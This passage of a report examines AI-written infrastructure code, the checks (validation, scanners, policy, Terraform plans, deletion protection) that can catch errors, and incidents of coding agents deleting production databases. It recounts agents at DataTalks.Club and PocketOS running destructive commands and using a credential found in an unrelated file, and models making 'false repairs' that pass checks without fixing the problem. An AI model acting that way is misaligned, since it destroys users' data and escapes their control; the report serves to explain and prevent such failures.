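Li and colleagues tried to fix the problem in the model itself by training CodeLlama further on GenSIaC, a set of examples meant to teach it about nine kinds of weakness. These include a password written directly into the code and a server that accepts connections from any address. They tested the models on 148 scripts containing 229 weaknesses, and on generating code from descriptions of such scripts.

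Their main measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's warnings that are right with the share of real weaknesses that it finds. A perfect score is 1. The additional training raised CodeLlama's best score from 0.303 to 0.858, well above the 0.592 that GPT-4 scored without it. The code's score for functional correctness also rose, from 0.793 to 0.931, so at least in this case, better security did not make the code less functional.

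The F1 score measures how well the model spots weaknesses, including in code it is writing, but not how many remain in the finished file. Li and colleagues note that a model often can't remove a weakness without more information from the user. If a script needs a password, for example, the model can warn against writing it into the file, but someone has to decide where the company keeps its passwords.

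All the models compared date from 2023. The result shows that a small amount of specialised training can make a weak model much better at recognising known problems, but it doesn't show that current models need that training.

### Results for models released in 2026

Some studies have tested models released in 2026, but their results don't establish a current failure rate. In tests by Vargas and colleagues, 85.3% of GPT-5.4's files passed Terraform's syntax check. Shaw's study included Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and only 27% to 35% of the files from its leading models passed the equivalent checks.

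The tasks explain much of this difference. Vargas and colleagues asked for fairly small pieces of Amazon infrastructure. In forty of his scenarios, Shaw asked for whole systems. The models' answers to these averaged about 50 resources, and an error in any one of them could invalidate the file. Shaw also used four IaC formats and several cloud providers.

Both figures come from a single attempt with no feedback. An agent that can run the syntax check itself would see the error and try again, and the earlier experiments suggest it would fix many of the failures. The figures therefore probably understate how often an engineer using an agent ends up with a file that parses. Zhang and colleagues' deployment figures are also dated, because the models they tested are all well over a year old.

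### Recovering a specification from existing code

In the examples so far, someone told the model what to build. In *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments*, Grynets, Fursov and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could work this out from an application's code. They took three small applications, each with several parts, such as a website, a database and a program connecting them. They removed the files that Docker, a tool for running software in isolated containers, uses to build the parts and start them together, then asked GPT Codex 5.3 to write replacements.

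Two of the three applications ran at the first build, and the third ran with a newer version of the Rust programming language. The model found every service the applications needed and the ports they used. In one project it found a file with a database password and correctly set it up as a Docker secret, which keeps the password out of the main configuration.

The model did much worse on decisions that the application could run without. In all three cases it put every part of the application on one network, where each could reach the others. In the two applications where the developers had kept the connecting program private, the model made it reachable from outside the container network. It also kept a development web server in both, where the developers had provided one suitable for public use.

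Grynets and colleagues explain this by dividing the information into four kinds. Some facts, such as a port number, are written directly in the code. A model can derive others by comparing several files, for example that the website depends on a database. Some values, such as a new password, can be anything as long as every part uses the same one. The remaining decisions exist only in someone's head or in a company policy. For example, code can show that the website connects to the database, but usually not that a third program must be prevented from connecting to it.

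The researchers propose that developers write a short specification containing only the decisions that can't be inferred from the code, but they didn't test whether this improves the results. Their experiment was also very small. The model may have seen the three projects in training, since they are public demonstrations, and this could have made the task easier, but it still missed the developers' network boundaries.

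### Why deployment improves faster than intent and security

If a script requests a type of machine that doesn't exist, Amazon returns an error, and the model can read it, change the line and try again. If the script requests a database that is open to the internet, Amazon usually builds it, because some customers want one. Amazon also builds a database with 50 gigabytes of disk when the engineer wanted 500. In both cases the command succeeds, so a feedback loop based on deployment errors ends without catching the problem.

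The same difference probably affects training. Developers can automatically reward a model for code that parses and runs, as they do with other programs, but it is much harder to reward it for doing what the user wanted but didn't state.

Feedback from a source other than the cloud provider can improve security. Vargas and colleagues gave models the scanners' findings and one chance to revise their code. GPT-5.4's pass rate on Trivy rose from 17.7% to 61.4%. On Checkov, its pass rate rose only from 0.5% to 2.8%, and Claude Opus 4's rose from 8.5% to 20.8%. Trivy's findings named a specific resource to correct, while Checkov's more often required adding parts, such as logging or new encryption keys. The revised group excluded files that had already passed both scanners, so the before and after figures aren't strictly comparable.

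Models can also write code that better matches what the user intended if someone writes tests for it. Tarasova and colleagues gave models 100 tasks, each a change to an existing project written with Amazon's Cloud Development Kit, which lets engineers describe infrastructure in ordinary programming languages. Tests checked whether the new code created the right resources with the right permissions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of twenty models from 2025 or earlier, completed 34% of the tasks on its first attempt. It completed 44% after one round of brief feedback and 64% with the full test output.

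The researchers warn that the full output often included the value the test expected, so the model could copy the answer without understanding the fault. The 64% figure is therefore too optimistic for ordinary work. The tests were also slow to prepare, since an experienced engineer could produce only about five good tasks a day. Few engineers will write tests before asking for one database, but most can at least state the disk size and who should be able to reach the data, and then check the file against that list.

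## The checks a deployment script can go through before it runs

Suppose the ordering service has been running for six months when the company's security team notices that its database stores data unencrypted. The engineer asks the assistant to encrypt it, and the assistant adds one line to the file, the last setting here:

```
resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
  engine              = "postgres"
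  # other settings, unchanged
  skip_final_snapshot = true
  storage_encrypted   = true
}
```

The new line is valid and would be the right setting for a new database, but on this one it would delete six months of orders. Amazon lets customers encrypt a database of this kind only when they create it, according to AWS's *Encrypting Amazon RDS resources*, so Terraform can match the file only by deleting the old database and building an empty, encrypted one. The `skip_final_snapshot` line, which was already in the file, stops Terraform from saving a last copy before the deletion. That line is common in sample code, including an AWS example file that illustrates missing encryption.

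The engineer can find all this out before anything runs, but several of the usual checks would report no problem.

### Syntax checks and linters

The quickest check is `terraform validate`, which reads the configuration and reports errors such as a missing bracket, a misspelt setting or text where a number belongs. According to *terraform validate command*, part of the manual from Terraform's maker, HashiCorp, the command ignores existing state and doesn't check remote services. The new line therefore passes whether or not the orders database exists.

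Code can also pass validation and still be useless. In *Shift Left, Then Stack Deep*, Thakur describes building a product that generates Terraform code and lists mistakes that validation missed. They included network routing tables with no routes, firewall groups with no rules and access roles with no permissions, which were each valid but left the system as a whole unable to work.

A linter looks for likely mistakes in code that is otherwise valid. TFLint, for Terraform, can flag a machine size that Amazon doesn't offer. For scripts written for the Unix shell, the usual choice is ShellCheck. Suppose the assistant also writes a script to clear out old backups, with this line in it:

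```
rm -rf "$BACKUP_DIR/"*
```

The command `rm -rf "$BACKUP_DIR"/*` deletes everything in the folder named in `BACKUP_DIR`. If an earlier step fails to set that variable, the command becomes `rm -rf /*`, which starts deleting every file the user has permission to delete. ShellCheck warns about this without running the script and suggests a version that stops with an error when the variable is empty. It can't check whether the folder holds old backups or the only good ones.

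### Static scanners and why they disagree

A static scanner such as Checkov compares the file with a list of security rules and reports the ones it breaks. Before the edit, a scanner would have flagged the orders database because encryption is off by default, as *DB Instance Storage Not Encrypted* explains in the documentation for KICS, another scanner. After the edit, the warning disappears.

For this problem, Palo Alto Networks tells users only to set encryption to true. That is good advice for a new database, but the scanner checks only the file, so it can't detect that this database already holds orders. Check Point's *Ensure that encryption is enabled for RDS Instances* gives separate steps for existing databases, but the engineer would have to open that page to find them, and he has little reason to open it once the warning has gone.

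The scanners' severity ratings for the problem also differ. Palo Alto Networks rates it low, while KICS and Aqua Security, which makes the scanner tfsec, rate it high. Both ratings are defensible, because a vendor has to choose one rating for companies in different situations. This kind of encryption protects against someone who obtains the underlying storage, but not against an intruder who logs in to the database with a stolen password, since Amazon decrypts the data for anyone with access. A company that keeps medical records may be legally required to encrypt them anyway.

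Scanners also have different rules, which is partly why Checkov passed far fewer files than Trivy in the tests by Vargas and colleagues. If a setting's value comes from another file, one scanner may look it up while another treats it as unknown.

Running two scanners therefore finds more problems but also produces more unnecessary warnings. The Cloud Security Alliance's *IaC Security in the Age of AI* (2026), an opinion piece from an industry body, criticizes many scanners for flagging every possible issue without showing which ones matter. It recommends tools that fix the findings automatically. The encryption edit is the kind of change such a tool might make, so automatic fixes need the later checks as much as the assistant's code does.

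### Policy as code

Scanner vendors write general rules for all their customers, while policy as code lets a company write its own, such as which regions staff may use or which databases nobody may delete. A program then blocks any change that breaks these rules. The Cloud Security Alliance names two tools for policy as code, Open Policy Agent and HashiCorp's Sentinel.

The result depends on what the program reads. If the company's rule is that every database must have encryption, and the program reads only the configuration, the engineer's edit passes. The program can also read a saved Terraform plan. This rule for Open Policy Agent would stop the change:

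```
package terraform

deny contains msg if {
  some r in input.resource_changes
  r.type == "aws_db_instance"
  "delete" in r.change.actions
  msg := sprintf("This plan deletes %s", [r.address])
}
```

The rule checks the Terraform plan and flags any change that would delete an Amazon database. Terraform records a replacement as a deletion plus a creation, so the rule also flags the encryption edit, which would replace the database.

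A policy covers only the cases someone thought to include. This policy would allow a plan that deletes the company's stored files, because they have a different resource type. It would also block the safe way of encrypting the database, which involves a deletion, so the company needs a way to grant exceptions.

### The Terraform plan

The plan is the first standard check that compares the edit with the real database. Shortened to the lines that matter, the plan for the encryption edit looks like this:

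```
  # aws_db_instance.orders must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The symbol `-/+` means that Terraform will delete the resource and then create it again. Spacelift, which sells a service for running Terraform, calls it the symbol "to watch most carefully". The words "forces replacement" mark the setting that causes this, and the last line gives the number of deletions. In a real plan, these lines may be among dozens of others. The plan also does not list the orders, because Terraform manages the database server and not the rows inside it, so the reviewer has to know that "1 to destroy" means losing the orders.

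In *Terraform attempts to destroy existing `aws_db_instance` when trying to add `storage_encrypted`*, a post on HashiCorp's forum, a user adds the same line to a working database and finds that the plan would delete it. Someone replies with a link to the source code of Terraform's Amazon plug-in, where the developers marked the setting "ForceNew", meaning any change to it requires a new resource.

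A plan for an unrelated edit can also include a replacement. Another forum post, *RDS PostGres instance being destroyed and Created*, describes a minor change that didn't involve the database but whose plan included deleting it. The file had encryption turned on, but the team had built the database from an unencrypted snapshot (a saved copy of a database), so the file didn't match the real database. The team found the problem in a development system, a few days before they were due to set up the production one.

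Even writing a setting's existing value into a template can make a deployment tool try to replace a database. In *Can't push updates due to Cloudformation RDS template change*, a user of the hosting tool Convox was trying to release a small application update. Convox's generated template now set encryption to "false", where the old template had left it out. Amazon's CloudFormation treated this as a change that needed a new database, and the update failed only because CloudFormation doesn't replace resources with custom names. Reviewers therefore need to check the plan even when an edit looks harmless.

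HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* warns that a plan can go out of date, because other changes to the system may alter what an edit does by the time somebody applies it. An engineer can save the plan to a file, have a colleague review it and then apply that file. The file may contain passwords in readable form, so it needs the same protection as they do. Some teams also have a program check the plan's exit code, a number that Terraform returns when it finishes. With the detailed option on, a code of 2 means that the plan contains changes, but it doesn't distinguish a new label on a server from the deletion of a database.

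The plan also can't show every request that Amazon will refuse. AWS lists eight machine types, including `db.t2.micro`, that don't support encryption. If the orders database ran on one of these, the plan would probably look the same, because Amazon checks whether the machine type supports encryption when it receives the request. By default, Terraform deletes the old database before creating its replacement, so the orders database would already be gone when Amazon refused to create the new one.

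### Two settings that block the deletion

The engineer could have protected the database in the Terraform file with a few extra lines:

```
  lifecycle {
    prevent_destroy = true
  }
```

According to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*, this setting makes Terraform reject, with an error, any plan that would delete the database. The user who posted about `storage_encrypted` had turned it on, and it stopped the change at the planning stage. But the error message listed two ways to continue, one of which was to disable the protection. A hurried engineer might do that, and so might an AI assistant asked to get rid of the error.

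The setting protects the database only while it is in the configuration. If somebody removes the whole "orders" block, that removes the setting too, and Terraform deletes the database.

Amazon's deletion protection doesn't have this gap because Amazon stores the setting with the database. Tenable's *Ensure delete protection is enabled for Amazon Relational Database Service* explains that nobody can delete the database until someone turns the setting off. That includes a colleague using Amazon's website, where `prevent_destroy` has no effect. However, the plan still shows a replacement, and Amazon refuses the deletion only after Terraform has started applying the plan. The orders survive, but Terraform may already have made other changes in the plan.

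Using both makes sense because they cover different mistakes. A third setting, `create_before_destroy`, makes Terraform build the new database before deleting the old one, but the new one would still be empty, so the setting wouldn't protect the data.

### Encrypting the database safely

An engineer can encrypt the data in an unencrypted Amazon RDS database by taking a snapshot, making an encrypted copy of it and building a new database from that copy. *Convert an unencrypted AWS RDS instance into an encrypted one*, a guide for engineers who run the British government's website GOV.UK, shows how to do this with Terraform. The guide, last updated in March 2026, allows one to two hours of downtime.

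1. Take every application that writes to the database offline, and check that no connections remain open.
2. Edit the configuration to create the snapshot and its encrypted copy, and to switch off deletion protection. The plan should show these changes and nothing else.
3. Edit the configuration again to turn encryption on and to name the encrypted copy as the source of the new database. The plan should now show a replacement.
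4. Bring the applications back online.

The steps have to run in this sequence. If the ordering service were still running during step 2, customers could place orders after the snapshot, and those orders would disappear in step 3.

The plan in step 3 contains the same `-/+` symbol and the same "1 to destroy" as the dangerous plan. It is safe because it has an extra line, `snapshot_identifier`, with the name of the encrypted copy. So a reviewer can't judge a plan only by whether it includes deletions. When a plan replaces a database, she has to check where the new one will get its data.

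A shop that can't close for two hours can use a blue/green deployment, which AWS supports. A second, encrypted database runs alongside the first until the team switches over. AWS's *Encrypt an existing Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL DB instance* describes another option, copying the data with Amazon's migration service. AWS warns that the service doesn't automatically transfer sequences, the counters a database uses to number new rows. If the engineer forgets them, the new database could generate an order number that already exists.

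### A trial in a separate account

Unlike the checks so far, a trial in a separate cloud account builds real infrastructure, so it shows whether Amazon accepts the request and whether the application can connect to the result. Terraform has a command for this, `terraform test`, which HashiCorp says builds the infrastructure, checks it against conditions the engineer has written and then removes it.

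Testing the encryption edit in an empty account would miss the problem, because Terraform would create a new, encrypted database and every test would pass. To find the problem, the engineer has to build the old version first, put a few orders in it, apply the edit and check that the orders are still there. Any change to something that holds data needs the same kind of test.

Even a good trial leaves out many of the conditions of the real run. The test account may have different permissions and limits from the real one, and a change that takes a minute on ten rows may take hours on ten million.

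### Why infrastructure code has few tests

Ordinary software often comes with hundreds of small tests. For example, a programmer can test a sales tax function on her laptop in a fraction of a second by comparing its answer with the correct one. Infrastructure code is harder to test this way because running it creates real resources, which takes minutes and costs money, and the result depends on what is already in the cloud account. Rules also differ between providers and between hundreds of kinds of resource, so a test for an Amazon database is little help with a Google one.

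Chauhan (2026), in *IaC-Guard-V*, goes further and argues that unit tests, the small automatic tests of ordinary software, can't validate what infrastructure code does. That seems too strong, given that Terraform has a test command. Terraform also lets engineers put conditions in the configuration itself, such as HashiCorp's example of one that reports an error if a new server's disk isn't encrypted. But Terraform checks that kind of condition only after it has made the change. If the condition fails, Terraform can block other changes that depend on the server, but it doesn't undo the change it has already made.

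Tests are possible but take a lot of work, and somebody has to decide what the right answer is. Writing down an expected sales tax is easy, but testing that no change to a file can lose an order is harder, and few teams write such a test before they need it.

### Staged rollout and restore

In a staged rollout, a team applies a change to a less important copy of the system before the one customers use. GOV.UK's engineers have separate integration, staging and production versions of their databases, so they can rehearse the encryption steps before doing them on live data. Rehearsing can reveal problems that don't appear in any file, such as an application that fails to reconnect afterwards.

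A test in staging works only if the staging and production databases are alike. Suppose a colleague rebuilt the staging database last month and switched encryption on. The engineer's edit would then change nothing in staging, and he would take this as a good sign, but the same edit would delete the production database. He should compare the plans for the two systems as well as check whether the change succeeded. He also can't test the change by encrypting 5% of a single database, the way a team might release a new web page to 5% of visitors.

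If everything else fails, the team has to undo the change. With ordinary software this often means reinstalling the previous version, but undoing the database change would do further harm. Amazon doesn't let customers turn encryption off either, so changing the line back to "false" would make Terraform delete the new database, along with any orders saved in it, and build a third one.

The engineer can recover the data only from a saved copy, and shouldn't assume that one exists. The `skip_final_snapshot` line prevents the snapshot that would otherwise be taken just before the database is deleted. AWS also takes automatic snapshots, but warns that CloudFormation deletes them when it replaces a database and keeps only manual ones. Before a risky change, the engineer should take a manual snapshot and check that it restores to a working database.

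If he restores the new database directly from an unencrypted snapshot and leaves encryption on in the file, he recreates the mismatch from the forum post. In *I'm creating a RDS mysql instance from a snapshot*, a user of Pulumi, another IaC tool, did this and got no error, but the database was unencrypted and Pulumi tried to replace it on every run.

### IaC-Guard-V and false repairs

Several of these checks can run automatically, and a program can send their results back to the model. Chauhan built IaC-Guard-V to test this approach on security repairs. It gives a model a file with a known problem, then puts the repaired file through four checks, which he calls gates.

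| Gate | What it checks |
|---|---|
| V1 | Checkov can read the repaired file |
| V2 | The original warning has gone |
| V3 | No new kind of warning has appeared |
| V4 | How much of the file the model changed |

A repair counts as a verified fix if it passes the first three checks. Chauhan records the result of the fourth, V4, but doesn't require a repair to pass it, because there is no agreed limit on how large a repair may be.

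V2 is meant to catch a repair that looks sensible but fixes a different problem. In Chauhan's main example, a server's disk lacked encryption. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the disk unencrypted and removed the server's public internet address. A reviewer might easily have approved this change, since it also sounds like a security improvement. After the framework reported that the original warning was still there, the model added the encryption on its second attempt.

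V3 catches repairs that cause a new problem. With only a simple prompt, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick caused one in 45% of its repairs to files for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. V4 shows when a model has rewritten far more than it needed to. With the same prompt, the typical Llama repair to a Terraform file changed a number of lines equal to almost half the original file.

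The test set has 70 files, 50 for Terraform and 20 for Kubernetes, each with a different problem. Three models each tried to repair every file in three ways, for 630 runs in total. In the first, the model was asked only to fix the security problem. In the second, it also received the rule, the resource and the line numbers, and had to return its answer in a fixed format. The third began with the same detailed prompt, but the model then received the check results and could try again twice. The table shows the verified fixes for Terraform.

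| Model | Simple prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 34% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 32% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 42% | 70% |

Every Terraform repair passed V1, the parsing check, so passing it is almost no evidence that a repair worked. Feedback greatly improved the results of all three models, and nearly all of the gain came by the second attempt. With feedback, though, Sonnet failed to fix three files that it fixed with the simple prompt. On Kubernetes, the two Claude models fixed everything on the first attempt, and Llama's fix rate rose from 45% with the simple prompt to 100% with feedback.

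Feedback helped most with resources open to the public, where verified fixes rose from 17% with the simple prompt to 94%. For insecure default settings, they rose only from 33% to 47%. Chauhan concludes that checking matters more than the choice of model, since Llama with feedback beat Opus without it at about a twelfth of the cost per fix. The point about cost is fair, but Opus was still 22 percentage points ahead on Terraform when both had feedback.

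Oddly, models did worse when the prompt told them exactly what to fix. Chauhan suggests that they focused on the resource named in the prompt and missed others in the same file with the same fault. The scoring probably explains part of the difference. V2 requires the warning to disappear from the whole file, so some of the "false repairs" may have correctly fixed the named resource and failed only because other resources still had the fault.

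The 92% result also depends heavily on Checkov. The files came from Checkov's own test suite, its warnings were the feedback, and its scans determined which repairs had worked. The result shows that a good model can satisfy a scanner when given the scanner's warnings, but real company files are longer and messier. V3 can also miss new problems because it compares kinds of warning. If one database in a file is already open to the internet, a repair that opens a second one adds no new kind of warning and passes.

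More importantly for the orders database, none of the gates runs a Terraform plan. The encryption edit would pass all of them because Checkov can read the file, the original warning is gone, no new one has appeared, and only one line has changed. Models fixed missing encryption more reliably than any other problem, at 97% with feedback. That's an excellent result for a new database, but for an existing one the framework would count an edit that deletes every order as a verified fix.

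### A second model as reviewer

A scanner checks a fixed list of rules. Some teams also use another model to review the code, mainly because it can look for what is missing. In Thakur's product, one model lists the resources a system needs, and a review step checks the list before anyone generates code. This step checks, for example, whether every routing table has a route and whether the list covers everything the user requested. A second review covers all the finished files together, to find parts that are valid but wrongly connected.

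Thakur prefers to check the list first because adding a missing resource there is trivial, while adding it later means rewriting and retesting code. His reasoning is sensible, but he is describing his own product and gives no figures for how many errors the reviews catch.

A second model is a weaker safeguard if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first, and Chauhan's results suggest that this happens. Even with feedback, Sonnet failed on 16 of the 50 Terraform files and Llama on 15. If their failures were independent, both would have failed on about five of the same files (16 × 15 ÷ 50). They both failed on eleven, although different companies make the two models. Opus failed on only four files, and Sonnet and Llama also failed on all four.

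In two of those four cases, the test was at fault because it couldn't distinguish the repaired resource from others in the file. Without those two cases, Sonnet and Llama still shared nine failures, compared with about four expected by chance. The numbers are small, and the models were repairing files, not reviewing each other's work. But a reviewer that struggles with the same files as the writer will probably miss some of the writer's mistakes.

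One likely reason is that models learn from much of the same public material, where the standard answer to a warning about an unencrypted database is to set `storage_encrypted` to true, often with no mention of existing data. A second model trained on the same advice may well approve the edit. If it sees only the file, it is also missing the same information as the first model, because the file doesn't show that the database already exists and holds six months of orders.

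The engineer can narrow that gap by giving the reviewing model the Terraform plan along with the code and asking what Terraform would delete and where the replacement would get its data. The plan includes the words "forces replacement", and even a model with the same tendencies as the first has a good chance of detecting them.

Thakur hasn't decided whether to keep using a model for reviews or move to fixed rules. Fixed rules don't invent things, but they need maintenance, while a model can handle a new kind of resource without being updated. The short policy shown earlier is better for deletions because it gives the same result every time. The model is more useful for questions no rule covers, such as whether the engineer asked for the extra firewall opening on line 40.

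## What happens when the assistant runs the commands itself

A scanner's warning or a Terraform plan can prevent damage only if a person or program acts on it before the script runs, and an agent may write and run a script within seconds. Suppose the engineer gives an agent his own login to the company's cloud account and asks it to encrypt the orders database. The agent adds the line and runs the plan, which contains the words "forces replacement". A good model may well stop there and report the problem. If it doesn't, and Terraform's request for a typed "yes" is turned off, the agent will apply the plan and the database will be gone before anyone has read the warning, so the first person to notice may be a customer whose order is missing.

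### What a credential allows

A credential is a password, key or token that a provider accepts as proof of permission. Amazon checks the credential sent with each request and carries out the action if the credential allows it. Amazon doesn't check whether a person or an agent typed the command, or whether anyone wanted the result.

People often try to limit an agent with an instruction instead, such as "don't touch production" (the live system that customers use). The instruction makes a deletion less likely, perhaps much less likely, but it goes only to the model, not to Amazon. If the model produces a delete command anyway, the credential still allows it.

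The engineer can set a firmer limit by giving the agent a login of its own with fewer permissions. In Amazon's format, the rules for that login could look like this:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "rds:Describe*",
      "Resource": "*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "rds:DeleteDBInstance",
      "Resource": "*"
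    }
  ]
}
```

The first rule lets the agent look up the settings of the company's databases. The second makes Amazon refuse any request to delete one, even if another rule would allow it. The agent could still write the encryption edit, but trying to apply it would not delete the orders.

Like the policy against deletions, this limit blocks the safe method of encrypting the database. It protects the database server but not the rows inside, which an agent with the database password could still delete. It applies only to this login, so it doesn't help if the agent finds a more powerful credential in another file.

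### The deletion at DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a second website to Amazon's cloud. About an hour after he started, the agent deleted the live course platform and its database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards. Grigorev teaches Terraform, so he knew well what its commands do. His *How I Dropped Our Production Database* is the most detailed account, and he added more in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

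Before the agent ran anything, Claude recommended that he use a separate Terraform project for the new site, which could have avoided the problem. He refused because sharing the existing network would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. As a result, one Terraform project, with one state file, covered both the new site and the course platform.

That state file was on his old computer. He had recently changed laptops and assumed without checking that the file was in S3, Amazon's online storage. Without it, Terraform planned to build the whole existing system again. The plan listed about a hundred new resources, when he expected five or six.

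Reading the plan would have been enough to stop the mistake, and he did notice that the list was far too long. But he was running Claude Code in a mode that skips permission requests, so the agent was already applying the plan while he was still thinking about the length of the list. He interrupted it after it had created some duplicates. Nolan (2026) explains in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that users can make Claude Code ask before it acts, but some prefer to let it carry on because that saves time.

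Grigorev then asked the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. In the interview, he recalls telling it to leave production alone and to show him a list first. He could have compared such a list with the resources in his Amazon account, but he doesn't mention reading one. The agent reported that it had identified the duplicates and was deleting them. This "sounded correct" to him, and he went to the old computer to pack up his Terraform folder.

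He copied the folder to the new laptop and pointed the agent to it so it could compare the old resources with the new ones. He thought the cleanup had finished, but it hadn't. The agent unpacked the archive into its working folder, which replaced the new state file with the old one. From then on, Terraform's record covered the live course platform. Running `terraform state list`, which prints the resources in a state file, would have shown this in seconds, but he had no reason to run it because he hadn't noticed the swap.

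The agent was having trouble removing the duplicates one at a time, so it proposed `terraform destroy` as "cleaner and simpler". This was reasonable advice for the state file Grigorev thought he was using, because the command would have deleted only the duplicates. But the command ran with the old file, and it deleted the database, the private network, the load balancers and the servers behind the course platform.

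Like apply, the destroy command normally waits for a "yes", but according to his timeline the agent ran it with automatic approval, so nobody had to read the list of deletions. His accounts of his own role differ slightly, since in the first he didn't stop the agent, while in the interview he remembers thinking "Let's nuke it". Either way, he had a chance to object and accepted a command whose effect had changed since he last looked.

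Deletion protection in Terraform or at Amazon could still have saved the database, but he turned on both only afterwards. When the site went down, he wasn't especially worried because he thought he could rely on the backup Amazon made every night at 2 a.m. Then he found that the automated backups had disappeared with the database. Amazon's event log still listed the latest one, but the link didn't lead to a backup.

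He partly blames himself for never having fully tested a restore. A test would have been useful, but it might not have exposed this problem, because the backups would have restored while the original database still existed. To learn that deleting the database would also delete its backups, he would have had to delete a test database or read the relevant page of Amazon's documentation.

### Recovery and later safeguards

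Grigorev couldn't open a technical support ticket on his existing plan, so around midnight he upgraded, which added about 10% to his Amazon bill. Support replied in about 40 minutes and found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his own account. After a phone call and an internal referral, Amazon made the snapshot available about 24 hours after the deletion. He rebuilt the database from it, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. He hadn't arranged for that copy and couldn't restore it himself. Without it, he expected to lose the data from older courses for good.

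The table lists his main changes, with the likely effect each would have had on the night.

| Later safeguard | Likely effect on 26 February |
|---|---|
| State file in S3, available from any computer | Terraform would have recognised the existing system and created no duplicates |
| A separate Terraform project for the new site | The two sites would have had separate state files |
| No commands or file changes by the agent, with every plan read and run by him | The agent couldn't have swapped the state file, and he would have had to run the destroy command himself |
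| Deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS | Terraform would have refused the command, or failing that, Amazon would have kept the database |
| Backup files in S3, outside both the database and Terraform | He could have restored the data without waiting for Amazon |
| A nightly trial restore, in which a program builds a new database from the latest backup and counts the rows in a table | He would probably have had a recent copy ready to use |

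The third change is the strictest and the easiest to drop on a busy evening, because it gives up much of the time an agent saves. He didn't include it when he listed his guardrails in the later interview. Deletion protection takes less effort, but anyone with enough access can turn it off, including an agent using his login.

In the interview, Grigorev argues that blocking particular commands isn't enough, because a capable agent can often get the same result another way. He thinks an agent doing development work should have no access to production. For a company, that would mean separate cloud accounts. He kept a single account because he works alone and didn't want the extra administration, so he knowingly accepts some of the risk.

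Ferreira, in *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, criticises Grigorev for not limiting the agent's permissions from the start. The criticism is fair, and close to Grigorev's own conclusion. Grigorev also says he would never have unpacked the production state file and then run the destroy command if he had been working by hand. This is plausible. He made the early mistakes himself, but the agent swapped in the production state file while his attention was elsewhere.

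### The deletion at PocketOS

Grigorev at least knew that the agent was about to run a destroy command, whereas at PocketOS an agent deleted data when nobody had asked for a deletion. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and customer records, and it kept its data with the hosting company Railway. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder published his account a day or so later (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), and Railway published its own after recovering the data (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

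According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine job in staging, the company's test environment. It was running in the code editor Cursor, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When it ran into a credential problem, the agent tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage where Railway keeps a customer's data. The volume belonged to production, and the request to delete it took nine seconds. Abdelwahab agrees that nobody told the agent to delete a database and that it was trying to fix something unrelated.

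The agent had found the necessary token in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and he didn't know it could also delete data. Abdelwahab confirms it gave access to the whole account.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Crane had a better option. Crane describes every Railway token as "effectively root", meaning it has unlimited power. Abdelwahab says Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and that a project token could be limited to one environment, though he admits Railway didn't make the choice obvious. Each seems partly right. A token limited to staging would probably have protected production, but none of the tokens Abdelwahab lists is limited to a single kind of action, such as changing web addresses.

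Their accounts of the recovery differ mainly because they wrote at different times. When Crane posted, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. The volume's backups had been deleted with it, and he had restored a three-month-old copy. Customers were arriving to collect cars on Saturday morning, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

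Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that PocketOS now has all its data back. Crane later confirmed the recovery, according to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*. PocketOS was therefore without its recent data for more than a day, but did not lose it permanently. News reports based only on Crane's first post make the loss look worse than it was, although the recovery came too late to help rental firms with customers waiting that Saturday.

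### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done this. It replied with a list of rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Although Crane calls the reply a confession, the model produced it by continuing the preceding text, which included the deletion and an accusing question. The explanation may be correct, but it isn't reliable evidence of what led to the command.

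The reply is more useful for the rules it quotes, which Crane says match Cursor's published instructions and his own project's rules. The quoted rule about destructive actions covered commands for git, a tool that tracks versions of code, so it didn't strictly forbid deleting a volume. Another rule, never to guess, clearly did apply. A better rule might well make a similar deletion less likely, but Crane is still right on the broader point that standing instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing". Railway accepted the token and would have done so whatever rules the model had been given.

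Railway has since given customers 48 hours to reverse a volume deletion requested directly by a program. These requests used to take effect at once, while deletions made on its website already had the 48-hour delay. The delay is a good safeguard because it works regardless of the agent's instructions or the token it finds. Abdelwahab goes too far, though, when he claims that an agent can't go rogue if it connects through Railway's newer service for AI tools. That service offers only a fixed set of actions, but an agent can still choose the wrong one.

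The delay also can't undo every deletion. In a thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data from inside a database asked for the same kind of rescue as PocketOS. The reply was that the situations were very different, because Railway's safeguards were for the deletion of a whole volume. The customer's volume was still there, and only its contents were gone.

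### The AWS Cost Explorer interruption

AWS Cost Explorer, a service that shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending, was interrupted in December 2025. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an AI agent had caused the interruption, but Amazon denied this. The table compares the newspaper's version, as summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, with statements by Amazon.

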